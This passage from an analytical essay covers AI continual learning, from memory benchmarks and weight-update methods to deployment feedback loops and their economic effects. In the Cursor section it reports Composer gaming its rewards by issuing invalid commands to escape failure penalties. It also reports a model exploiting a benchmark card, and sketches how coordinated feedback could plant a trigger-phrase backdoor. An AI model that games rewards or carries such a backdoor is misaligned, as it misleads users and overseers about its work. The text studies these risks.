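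*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such systems improve with experience. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so remembering how the database works helps. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, which makes some of that knowledge wrong.

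A strong model might score well on such a task without learning anything. The researchers therefore ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every question. They defined the gain as

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, it has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, or 25 per cent. The best system's average gain over the six tasks was about the same.

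| Model | How it kept its experience | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in context | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, with compaction | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in context | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% | $63 |
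| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. The table only partly supports this, because Mem0 matched the full history on gain, although its overall score was lower. The margins of error are also wide (±9 points for GPT-5.4 with its full history), so the smaller differences mean little.

Agents kept relying on early, incorrect conclusions after feedback had contradicted them, and they gave too much weight to the latest examples. They learned almost nothing on a task involving epidemiological studies, apparently because misleading correlations threw them off. A larger context window would not fix these errors, since the evidence was often already in the context. However, each test had only a few dozen problems, and the models dated from the spring of 2026 or earlier.

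Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested models on a longer task, a board game called Earthborne Rangers that is obscure enough for models not to know it from training. The models played the opening part 10 or 30 times, and each game takes an experienced person two to four hours. The researchers encouraged the models to take notes and told them that only the last fifth of the games would count.

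None of the three leading models tested in July improved with practice. They lost cards to avoidable damage more than three times as fast as an expert, and did little to explore the decks a player can build. A guide written by an experienced player raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better test of learning, which compares a model's best score after ten games with its best score when it gets only two. In July, the differences were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. But in October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives in one setting with ten games than with two, and other leading models gained two or three.

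High scores alone are not evidence of learning in this game. GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped because it found a way to exploit one powerful card, which Epoch AI has since banned. A model can also start out better at the game. The comparison between ten games and two allows for this, but it may understate how much notes can help. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch declined because it wanted to measure whether models would do this unprompted.

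### Changing weights without losing what they hold

Training a model further on new material stores that material in the weights, but can destroy much of what the model learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because different skills share many of the same weights, so adjusting the weights to suit a new example can change values that other skills need. Ordinary training avoids the problem by shuffling the data, so that examples of every kind keep recurring and correct these changes. But a deployed model encounters its work in sequence, perhaps a month of invoices followed by a month of contracts.

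The usual remedy for catastrophic forgetting is replay, which mixes old training data with the new. Replay works, but the more the model learns, the more old data it has to rehearse. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from experience.

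Another approach is to freeze the original weights and train a small module beside them. The most common version is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If W is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA leaves W alone and has the model use

W + B × A

where B and A are two narrow tables that training can change. A table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns has 4.2 million weights. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, they have only 131,000 between them, or 3 per cent as many. The module lasts as long as the developer keeps it, and removing it restores the original model. Transformer compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook, which is useful for altering a recipe but would not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

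LoRA doesn't prevent forgetting while the module is in use, because the model then uses the sum of the old and new weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights, then checked how well it still answered other questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89 per cent when they trained all the weights, by 71 per cent with LoRA, and by 11 per cent with their own method, which changes only a few selected weights. With their method, the model also learned at least as many of the new facts as it did with the other two.

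Their method depends on a memory layer, which replaces one of the model's ordinary layers with a pool of a million slots. For each token, the model looks up the few dozen slots that best match what it is processing and combines their contents. A new fact therefore involves only a tiny part of the pool. Some of those slots also do general work, such as helping with grammar, and changing them would damage everything else. To find the slots specific to a fact, Lin and colleagues borrowed a formula from document search:

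score = share of this batch's look-ups that go to the slot × ln((N + 1) ÷ (n + 1))

N is the number of batches in a sample of general text, and n is how many of them use the slot. If N is 1,000, a slot that gets 5 per cent of the look-ups and appears in only 9 general batches scores 0.05 × ln(1,001 ÷ 10), or 0.23. A slot that gets 10 per cent of the look-ups but appears in all 1,000 general batches scores zero, because ln 1 is zero. At each step the researchers changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots, one in every 2,000. The model forgot more when they changed every slot it looked up.

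The original experiment needed a model that had memory layers from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to models that have already been trained, and again finds rapid learning with little forgetting. Conventional training, which updates all the weights, taught the models less in these tests and badly damaged their mathematical reasoning. Both studies tested whether models could answer questions about new facts. Learning to edit videos or handle a difficult client might involve changes across much more of the network, so updating so few weights might not be enough.

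### Models that write their own training data

A single statement of a fact is poor training material. Lin and colleagues reworded each of their trivia facts to fill a batch of 64. In a second experiment, they generated varied versions of each of 1,824 Wikipedia passages. The conventional methods learned much better from this richer material than from the trivia facts, but they still forgot more than the memory layer did.

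In a system called SEAL, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write its own training material. Given a passage, the model writes out what follows from it, and the system trains a copy of the model on that text. The system then tests whether the updated copy can answer questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, gradually makes the model better at writing text that leads to correct answers. What the model learns from this text lasts because it is stored in the weights.

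This takes a lot of computation, because judging one lesson means training and testing a copy of the model. It also needs questions with known answers, which are rare in office work. Asawa and colleagues note that researchers have mostly tested such methods on prepared data, rather than testing whether a system improves over a series of related tasks. Even with better lessons, new learning can overwrite old, so a system like SEAL would still need a way to limit forgetting.

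In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel considered a more ambitious version, in which a model turns a client's general comments into a set of practice problems and trains on them. He thought this would be very hard and might not work for many kinds of task. Greenblatt replied that for the podcast work Patel described, ordinary further training with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, and an AI could run the process. He thought the main thing missing was an easy-to-use product.

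### Weights that change during use

Test-time training goes further by updating weights while the model reads. Titans, which Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, adds a small neural network that serves as long-term memory. The network predicts associations in the incoming text. When a prediction is badly wrong, the text counts as surprising and the network adjusts its weights to store the association. Older associations gradually fade. According to Transformer, the main model stays frozen and draws on the memory as it runs.

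The memory never grows, so using it doesn't take more computation as the text gets longer. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Titans was more than 90 per cent accurate on texts of a million tokens in a test of combining scattered facts. But each update needs extra computation that normally happens only in training. The largest version of Titans had 760 million weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model.

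Nested Learning, by the same researchers, starts from the observation that parts of a transformer adapt at two extreme speeds. Its attention mechanism adjusts to every token but keeps nothing once the text is gone, while its other layers keep what they learned in training and never adjust. Their model, Hope, adds layers that update at various speeds in between, so that the fast ones take in new material at once and the slow ones preserve what the model has already learned. After some further training, Hope stayed above 90 per cent accuracy on texts of 10 million tokens, which would be about three months of work for the AI in the office job.

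In another experiment, closer to learning a skill, models had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, models largely forgot the first language when they learned the second. With three levels of adjustable layers, the model did nearly as well as when it learned only one language.

These changes outlast a session only if the provider saves the altered weights. Running separate weights for each user would be costly, and in Hope almost all the weights can change. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was no breakthrough and probably just made models forget somewhat less. He pointed out that people still had to supply neatly packaged data, whereas a worker has to notice what is worth learning. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, also doubted it would be enough.

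### Reinforcement learning on live feedback

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has already used its customers' reactions to update a model's weights. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and from each one Cursor can learn whether the user accepted a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company uses this data to train the model.

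In their simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and nothing if it makes none. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25 per cent. Each update is valid only if calculated from data produced by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect users' reactions to it before the next update. At the time, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

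The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 per cent larger share of them. If the number of opportunities was the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Most of the improvement came from the model learning when not to make a suggestion.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the same approach for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, estimates users' satisfaction from their responses, and adjusts all the model's weights. If the new version passes a set of tests, it goes to every user. A cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. These gains are small, and without a figure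 for how many cycles produced them, they can't show how fast a model improves when the process runs for months.

The model also learned unwanted behaviors. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, it would have edited less and less. Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the rewards. They argue that cheating is easier to notice with real users, who complain when their work doesn't get done, than in a simulation, where it only raises the score.

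### Sparse feedback, few examples and hostile input

Cursor's method relies on an enormous amount of feedback. An office worker whose manager comments once a day gets only about 250 comments a year. Each may cover hundreds of decisions, and the worker has to figure out which one the manager disliked. Jackson and colleagues expect this problem to grow as agents take on longer tasks, because users will respond less often. But each response would be more informative, since the user would be judging a finished piece of work.

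People fill the gaps by judging their own work. Greenblatt argues in his reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that a model could do the same, provided its judgement stays sound while it trains to satisfy that judgement. Composer's broken commands are an example of what can go wrong when a model trains against a flawed measure of success.

The other difficulty is that models need more examples than people do. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime involves very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations and that a large training run will soon use 10²⁷, more than 3,000 times as many. If models could learn as much from each example as the best people do, with a similar amount of computation, existing hardware would almost immediately produce vastly superhuman AI. He infers that models will either keep needing more examples or have to use far more computation on each. AI companies can partly meet the need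 for examples by collecting experience from many users at once.

A malicious user of the kind Patel warns about might open thousands of accounts and praise a coding agent whenever it responds to an unusual phrase by using a certain insecure component. The model might then acquire a backdoor, a hidden weakness that appears only when someone uses that phrase. Cursor tests each version for lost abilities before release, but such tests would probably miss a weakness that needs a secret trigger. The damage could reach everyone if users shared the same weights, although honest users' feedback would dilute it, while separate weights for each user would confine it to the attacker. The case for this danger so far rests more on argument than on published experiments with models that learn from live use.

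### Can notes replace learning in the weights?

Replying to Patel in Interconnects in the second half of 2025, Lambert argued that continual learning was a systems problem rather than a learning problem. He thought models did badly at jobs like Patel's mainly because nobody had given them the relevant information. He knew of no one who had put the whole context of their job into a form a model could easily read. An AI model estimated that everything published on Interconnects came to only 500,000 tokens, which would fit into an existing context window. Lambert expected such information to be managed better in 2026, and expected something that felt like rapid adaptation in about 2027. He thought this would work differently from human learning and saw no reason why it shouldn't.

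Patel still maintained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that AI could not do whole jobs as well as people if it had to pass written notes from one session to the next. He had conceded in 2025 that summaries might work better in software engineering, where so much of the work is text. The disagreement is therefore mostly about jobs in which experienced people know more than they can write down. An archive of Lambert's posts is small because it contains only finished work. It omits the drafts he rejected and his reasons for rejecting them, which may be what an assistant most needs to learn.

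The experiments give each of them some support. In the tests by Asawa and colleagues, the best system had its full history available and still captured only a quarter of the possible improvement, so supplying the information was not enough. But the same misleading patterns could also have caused errors in a model that stored its experience in its weights, and the researchers tested no such model. In Earthborne Rangers, stronger models began to learn from their notes between July and October without any new way of learning, which supports Lambert. Whether they would keep improving is less clear. Epoch AI found that 18 games helped little more than 10, but it stopped running the longer tests in September, before it reported the largest gains.

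A fair comparison would give the same model the same months of work twice, once letting it keep notes and once updating its weights, with equal computation each time. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark that addresses part of this question. It tests whether a system can combine a new fact with what it already knew, drop outdated beliefs and use a fact that the question doesn't mention. If models using notes did well on problems like these, that would be strong evidence for Lambert's view.

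Lambert and Patel could also both be right if a system combined two ways of learning. Lambert would be right about the first weeks in a job and Patel about the years after. Models already learn from a handful of examples in context, sometimes about as efficiently as people, but they don't retain what they learn. Training makes the learning last but needs many more examples. A system could keep the day's experience as text and later train the useful parts into its weights.

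### What developers have released

Released products mostly retain information as text. Claude and ChatGPT have memory features that summarise earlier conversations. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), which announces a model released in October, promotes a feature called Active Memory that keeps track of what matters to the user. A product can do this with fixed weights, so such a feature doesn't show that the model itself is learning. In its October response to the audit of its board-game test, Epoch AI agreed that notes and compaction were the only plausible ways for the leading models to learn in that test.

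Businesses can already change a model's weights. Google, for instance, lets customers adapt Gemini with LoRA. Each adaptation is a separate training job that someone has to prepare and start, so the model learns from its work only if the customer keeps repeating the process.

Cursor comes closest to continual learning in the full sense, because customers' use of the product makes lasting changes to the model they are using. But all users get the same slightly better coding agent, which hasn't learned any particular company's habits. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations. Live feedback is only a small part of how Cursor makes its models. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how the company built Composer 2.5 from the open weights of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, with further training on code and reinforcement learning in a simulated version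 of Cursor's own software.

Transformer reported in January that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The progress with notes is real, but in August Patel still described models that learn from daily work as something to prepare for. None of these products yet includes a model that improves at one customer's job over months, as a new employee would.

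## Whether learning from deployment would compound

A model that learned on the job like a new employee would be valuable, but its gains would not necessarily compound. Most employees learn more slowly the longer they do a job. A deployed model, however, has two advantages over an employee. It attracts more work to learn from as it improves, and each copy's experience could improve all the others.

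### One trip around the loop

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that put models through the whole loop several times. The models played two simple text games, crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes and pushing a box onto a target. Nobody told them the rules, but the game described the result of each move.

After a batch of games, the model read the records and wrote down general lessons. It won more often with these notes in its context window, but further notes stopped helping once they took up too much of the window. The researchers then trained the model to respond without the notes as it had with them, which moved the lessons into its weights. The updated model did better than the old one had with its notes. When it played again, its better games produced better lessons, and its success rate rose again.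 By the third round, one model's responses were also about 30 per cent shorter.

The experiment supports one step in the loop, in which a better model generates better experience. But each round had a fixed number of games, so the experiment did not test whether a better model would also get more use. The games were also set in tiny worlds with immediate, unambiguous feedback.

### Copies that pool what they learn

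In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that a model whose copies pool their experience might quickly become superintelligent, for practical purposes, without any further progress in algorithms. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". If 10,000 copies each worked 2,000 hours a year, together they would gain 20 million hours of experience annually, which would take one person 10,000 years.

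That December, Patel described a way this might work, which he credited to Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would each have the same core reasoning ability, plus the knowledge needed for one job. As they worked, they would send back what they learned to a central "hive mind" model, which would train on it in batches.

Pooling alone would speed up learning without making it explosive. If the number of copies stays at 10,000, they gain the same 20 million hours every year. Progress then slows if each extra hour teaches the model less than the one before. The gains compound only if improvements in the model bring in enough extra experience to outweigh these diminishing returns.

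### The condition for compounding

Let D be all the experience a model has learned from, and let A stand for everything else that makes it capable, such as its design and training compute. A simple version of the loop is

capability = A × D^b

new experience per month = capability^a

Here a is the percentage rise in use when capability rises by 1 per cent, and b is the percentage rise in capability from 1 per cent more experience. Substituting the first equation into the second and dividing by D gives the monthly growth rate of experience:

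A^a × D^(ab − 1)

As experience accumulates, this rate falls if a × b is below 1 and rises if a × b is above 1, in which case the loop sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues derive the same condition for a loop from capability to output to data and back, assuming data accumulates in step with output.

In a purely illustrative case, a is 2 and b is 0.2, so their product is 0.4. A developer redesigns its model, making it 10 per cent more capable. Use rises by about 20 per cent, and the extra experience eventually adds another 4 per cent to capability. The next rounds add 1.6 and 0.64 per cent, and the total gain levels off at about 17 per cent. With b at 0.2, the loop could sustain itself only if each 1 per cent gain in capability raised use by more than 5 per cent.

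Even the 4 per cent gain in capability would take a long time to arrive, because new experience adds to a large existing stock. If the model already has two years of experience, a third year with 20 per cent more use leaves it with 3.2 years' worth instead of 3. That is 7 per cent more experience, which raises capability by about 1.3 per cent.

### What is known about the two responses

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model a whole economy with this loop. Performing a task produces data about it, and a machine's productivity at the task is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power η (eta), which corresponds to b. They base this formula on the finding that language models' errors shrink as a power of the amount of training data. In their illustrations, they assume that η is 0.2. At that value, doubling the data raises productivity by 15 per cent, and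 doubling productivity takes 32 times as much data.

With a fixed stock of machines, the loop in their model cannot sustain itself. A machine that becomes 1 per cent more productive does about 1 per cent more work and produces about 1 per cent more data. So a is roughly 1, and a × b is roughly η, which they assume is below 1. In the long run, the share of tasks that people do shrinks ever more slowly. With η at 0.2, the economy has to reach about 16 times its current age for that share to halve. But in one simulation, automation slowed down only after machines had taken over about 95 per cent of tasks.

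The result changes if people invest some of the output in more machines. The extra machines produce more data, the data make every machine more productive, and the higher output pays for still more machines. Output in the model then becomes infinite by a definite date, however sharply the returns to data diminish. Ord's objection to such dates applies too, since it takes time to build machines and learn from their work.

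There are few measurements of b from real products. Driving is one of the largest deployment loops so far. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Tesla has collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving, and its target for safe driving without supervision is 10 billion. If b were 0.2, going from 9 to 10 billion miles would make the system only about 2 per cent better. People learn to drive in a few dozen hours, so Tesla's system learns little from each mile by comparison and has relied on an enormous number of miles to make up for it.

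*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2026) describes how NVIDIA used feedback to improve one of its AI assistants. Further training made one component 3.7 per cent more accurate. In another component, it let a model with 8 billion weights replace one with 70 billion, and the smaller model chose correctly 96 per cent of the time. Deployment data may therefore improve a product's cost and speed more than its capability, although a cheaper product could attract more use.

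Ordinary conversations can improve a model too. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares a model's original answer with the one it would have given if it had seen the user's next message. Training on the difference made models better at following instructions without harming their other abilities. This shows that b can be positive even without user ratings, but not how fast the benefit shrinks as conversations accumulate.

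Measuring how strongly use responds to capability is just as hard. A very rough benchmark comes from assuming that revenue measures use and grows only because models improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue roughly triples each year. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on its version of the ECI before late 2025, so each point would correspond to about 7 per cent more use. Use would then double with every 9.5 points or so, and the loop would sustain itself if doubling the experience from deployment added at least that much. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, doubling training compute adds only about 4.5 points.

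Use may have grown faster than revenue because prices fell. If use grew tenfold a year, deployment experience would have to add only as many points per doubling as training compute does. But some of the growth came from marketing and new products, so use responds less to capability than this calculation assumes. Either way, the requirement would be hard to meet. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what laboratories spend on data, let alone of how much capability each doubling adds.

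### What would weaken the loop

Both responses would probably decline as the loop ran. A model that has processed a million invoices has little to learn from the next one, so it needs unfamiliar work to keep improving. Farboodi and colleagues show that extending the loop to new kinds of work can be hard. They model a core of industries that share useful data, such as software, and a wider economy that learns little from the core. Stronger learning within the core can delay automation elsewhere, because the more productive machines become in the core, the more output is lost by using them anywhere else.

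The number of customers is also finite. If a model already does a tenth of the work that customers could give it, use can grow at most tenfold. With b at 0.2, ten times as much accumulated experience would make the model 58 per cent more capable, and this source of growth would then run out. Developers could run more copies without customers, but then nobody would react to the copies' work.

Merging the copies might destroy some of what they had learned. Suppose one law firm teaches its copy to write cautious contracts and another teaches its copy to write short ones. Both copies may have changed the same weights in different directions, and averaging those weights could produce a model that does neither well. In August 2026, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that merging copies might be harder than updating one customer's weights, though he expected developers to solve the problem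 eventually. A developer could instead train a single model on every customer's records, but it would need permission to collect them.

Many businesses would be reluctant to let models train on their work. Patel expects laboratories to subsidise customers who agree, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse. If a constant share of customers refuses, the loop has less data but neither a nor b changes. With b at 0.2, losing half the data would leave the model 13 per cent less capable than it would otherwise be. Refusals would do more damage if they became more common as models took on more sensitive work, because experience would then grow more slowly than use.

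### Slow and misleading feedback

Experience is most useful when someone can tell quickly whether the work succeeded. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, finds that deployment loops have worked best where success is easy to detect. Early large-scale experiments with robots focused on grasping, because a robot can detect on its own whether it is holding an object. For harder tasks, people or trained models have to judge the result. In office work, a bad hiring decision may take a year to become obvious, and by then many other things will have affected the outcome.

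Delays before release also slow the loop. Patel points out that Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. A model that learned mainly from customers would have missed four months of experience, so he expects laboratories to feel pressure to release their best models sooner.

Misleading feedback can make a model worse. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) gave small models 30 tasks a day, had simulated users react to each attempt, and trained the models each night on the attempts a judge accepted. The 127 runs lasted from two weeks to a year. Models that judged their own work improved at first and then deteriorated.

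Kongsilp also built separate models to interpret the users' reactions. One version counted polite thanks as success, and three of its five runs collapsed. With a more careful version, four of five runs stayed close to the results from a judge with access to the true outcomes, but only for two weeks. The careful version accepted so few attempts that the models had little to learn from, and by day 60 they did no better than models that judged themselves.

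In another test, customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their request. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The models tested had at most 1.7 billion weights, and larger ones might be better at recognising politeness. But reading reactions better would not help when customers don't know what happened. In such work b could be negative, and more use would then make the model worse.

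### Is real experience the only source of general skill?

The deployment loop would matter much more if it were the only way to acquire general skill. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated AI research won't quickly produce a system that is superhuman at everything, because models become good only at what they can practise. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but few records of people doing the work. Software is an exception, since the code is the finished product. A model that needed fewer examples would still be unable to learn a job for which it had none.

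Reed doubts that laboratories could replace the missing experience with simulations. AI researchers in a data centre couldn't check whether a simulation had taught a skill they did not yet understand. Some information, such as whether customers will buy a new product, also doesn't exist until people act. An isolated laboratory might therefore keep raising its models' test scores without making them much better at real work. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

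If Reed is right, progress in most fields would be slower and more visible, because models would have to spend time in hospitals, factories and offices before they became excellent at the work there. Some evidence supports this view. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Cursor found it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, which is one reason it trains on real use.

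Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, disputes how much work lacks clear feedback. He thinks developers can break almost all computer work into steps and check each one. Preparing a tax return, for example, can take hours, but it involves steps such as finding a receipt or filling in a form. Models could then practise a great deal before any customer used them. This is more convincing for tax returns than for essays, which can be dull even when every sentence is correct.

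Skills may also transfer from one field to another. Farboodi and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that better coding can improve a model's general reasoning, though he wanted much more evidence. GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 also suggests that skills can transfer. AI's success in mathematics is weaker evidence against Reed, because computers can often check proofs.

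The main weakness in Reed's argument is the inference that a model which needs some real experience must need a great deal of it. A person can become a good manager after working at only a few companies. If automated researchers developed a model that learned as efficiently as a person, experience in a few hundred workplaces might be enough, and a laboratory could arrange that without deploying the model throughout the economy. Reed accepts that a laboratory might build its own factories and record the workers, but expects this to be slow and expensive. A direct test would be to train a model entirely on simulated work and measure how much real experience it then needed to learn a job. Deployment would be only a short last stage of training if the model needed weeks, but would determine how fast models improved if it needed years across thousands of companies.

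### How the two loops could strengthen each other

Automated research could strengthen the deployment loop by finding ways to learn more from each example or to combine copies' experience with less loss. In December 2025, Patel thought it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. AI has since solved famous mathematical problems without learning on the job, so his argument now looks weaker.

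Testing the new methods could still be difficult. Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems. A laboratory could use records of past sessions with customers, but these can't show how a customer would have reacted to a different answer. The most promising methods would therefore need trials with real users.

Learning from deployment could also help AI research, because an AI laboratory is a workplace. Agents doing research there produce experience that the laboratory already owns, their colleagues are experts, and many experiments give clear results within days. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes two gains, a smaller human share of research and cheaper AI labour, and learning on the job could bring both. An agent that spent a year seeing which experiments succeeded might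 take over choosing them. If it also learned to do its work in shorter responses, as in the experiment by Dong and colleagues, the same chips could run more AI researchers.

Research judgement would be harder to learn than coding, because an agent would get little practice at the most important decisions. A laboratory may run thousands of small experiments in a year but choose the design of a flagship model only once or twice.

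Two loops that are each too weak to sustain themselves could do so together. In the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, their strengths add up because both loops run through capability. Suppose the research loop has a strength of 0.6, in line with their rough calculation, and the deployment loop has an illustrative strength of 0.4. After a 10 per cent gain in capability, research would eventually add 6 per cent and deployment 4 per cent, so the next gain would be as large as the first. If the deployment loop had a strength of only 0.2, the two loops together would still turn the original 10 per cent into about 50 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for the research loop alone.

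The sum leaves out timing. The research loop might complete a cycle in months, while extra use could take years to make a large difference to the stock of experience. The sum also assumes that use can keep growing, although the two loops compete for chips. They are therefore much more likely to reinforce each other if the extra customers bring in enough revenue to pay for more chips.

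## From more capable AI to economic growth

Customers' spending can pay for more chips only if AI gets better at work that customers want done. But the research loop can keep running as long as AI gets better at AI research, even if AI improves slowly at everything else.

### When faster research doesn't reach the economy

Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into their model by separating two kinds of capability. Narrow capabilities help to find better algorithms and so feed back into AI progress, while broad capabilities raise economic output but do not contribute to AI research. Better algorithms improve both, though not necessarily at the same rate. The effect on the economy depends on the pass-through, the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency.

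Suppose AI research is accelerating, so that efficiency grows 15 per cent faster after each doubling. If the pass-through is constant, the growth of broad capability also speeds up by 15 per cent. But if the pass-through falls by 19 per cent with each doubling, perhaps because most jobs depend on data that better algorithms can't supply, the growth of broad capability slows by about 7 per cent (1.15 × 0.81 = 0.93). AI research would then keep accelerating while AI's usefulness to most employers grew more and more slowly.

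Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is the more likely kind in the near term. They imagine AI solving old mathematical puzzles and finding new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields remains slow. The line between the two kinds isn't sharp, since programming is both easy to check and worth a lot of money. Still, a model that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't replace Patel's video editor fits the narrow pattern well.

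### Weak links

Even when AI progress reaches the economy, it may raise output less than expected. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Economists call such essential, hard-to-improve tasks weak links.

Suppose all production needs two tasks of equal weight, and AI can do only the first. If the elasticity of substitution between them is ½, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task, X₁ and X₂:

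output = 2 ÷ (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

The same formula gives the average speed of a journey with two legs of equal length. If both legs start at the same speed, speeding up the first can at most double the average, because the second still takes as long as before. Likewise, if both tasks start at 1 and only one improves, output can't exceed 2, the same limit that a fixed stock of chips would set on research effort at this elasticity.

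As AI makes the first task cheaper, people also spend a smaller share of their income on it, so the economy gains less from further improvements in AI's ability to do it. In this example the share falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent when X₁ reaches 10. This shift in spending is the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Farming and manufacturing became far more productive, and their share of the economy shrank, while services that were slow to improve took up more of it.

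Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend this reasoning to any part of the economy. If work that now accounts for a share s of GDP became unlimited and free, and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They apply this to software, which is about 2 per cent of US GDP, and to a third of GDP, their rough figure for what the economy pays people for cognitive work.

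| Work that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Human cognitive work (33% of GDP) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by about as much as nine years of ordinary growth. With a σ of 0.75, GDP would more than triple, and with a σ of 1 it would become infinite. Much of the argument about weak links is therefore about the value of σ, which nobody can measure for an economy full of AI.

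History gives some support to a low value. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that desktop computer users have 100 million times as many transistors as their counterparts in the 1970s, yet are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate. US income per person has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Jones thinks AI could well break this pattern, but only after it has removed the vast majority of the weak links. Harm might come sooner than the benefits, because an attacker may need AI to excel at only one thing, such as breaking into the financial system.

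### Why the last tasks matter most

The calculation for cognitive work doesn't account for people moving to other tasks when AI takes over theirs. In the two-task example, unlimited AI in the first task doubles output. If everyone who used to do that task moved to the second, the weak link would have twice as many people, and output would double again. A formula in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the economic literature, extends this calculation to any share of tasks. The table gives the highest possible output when σ is ½ and machines are in unlimited supply, as a multiple of what people produced when they did every task themselves.

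| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers stay idle | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

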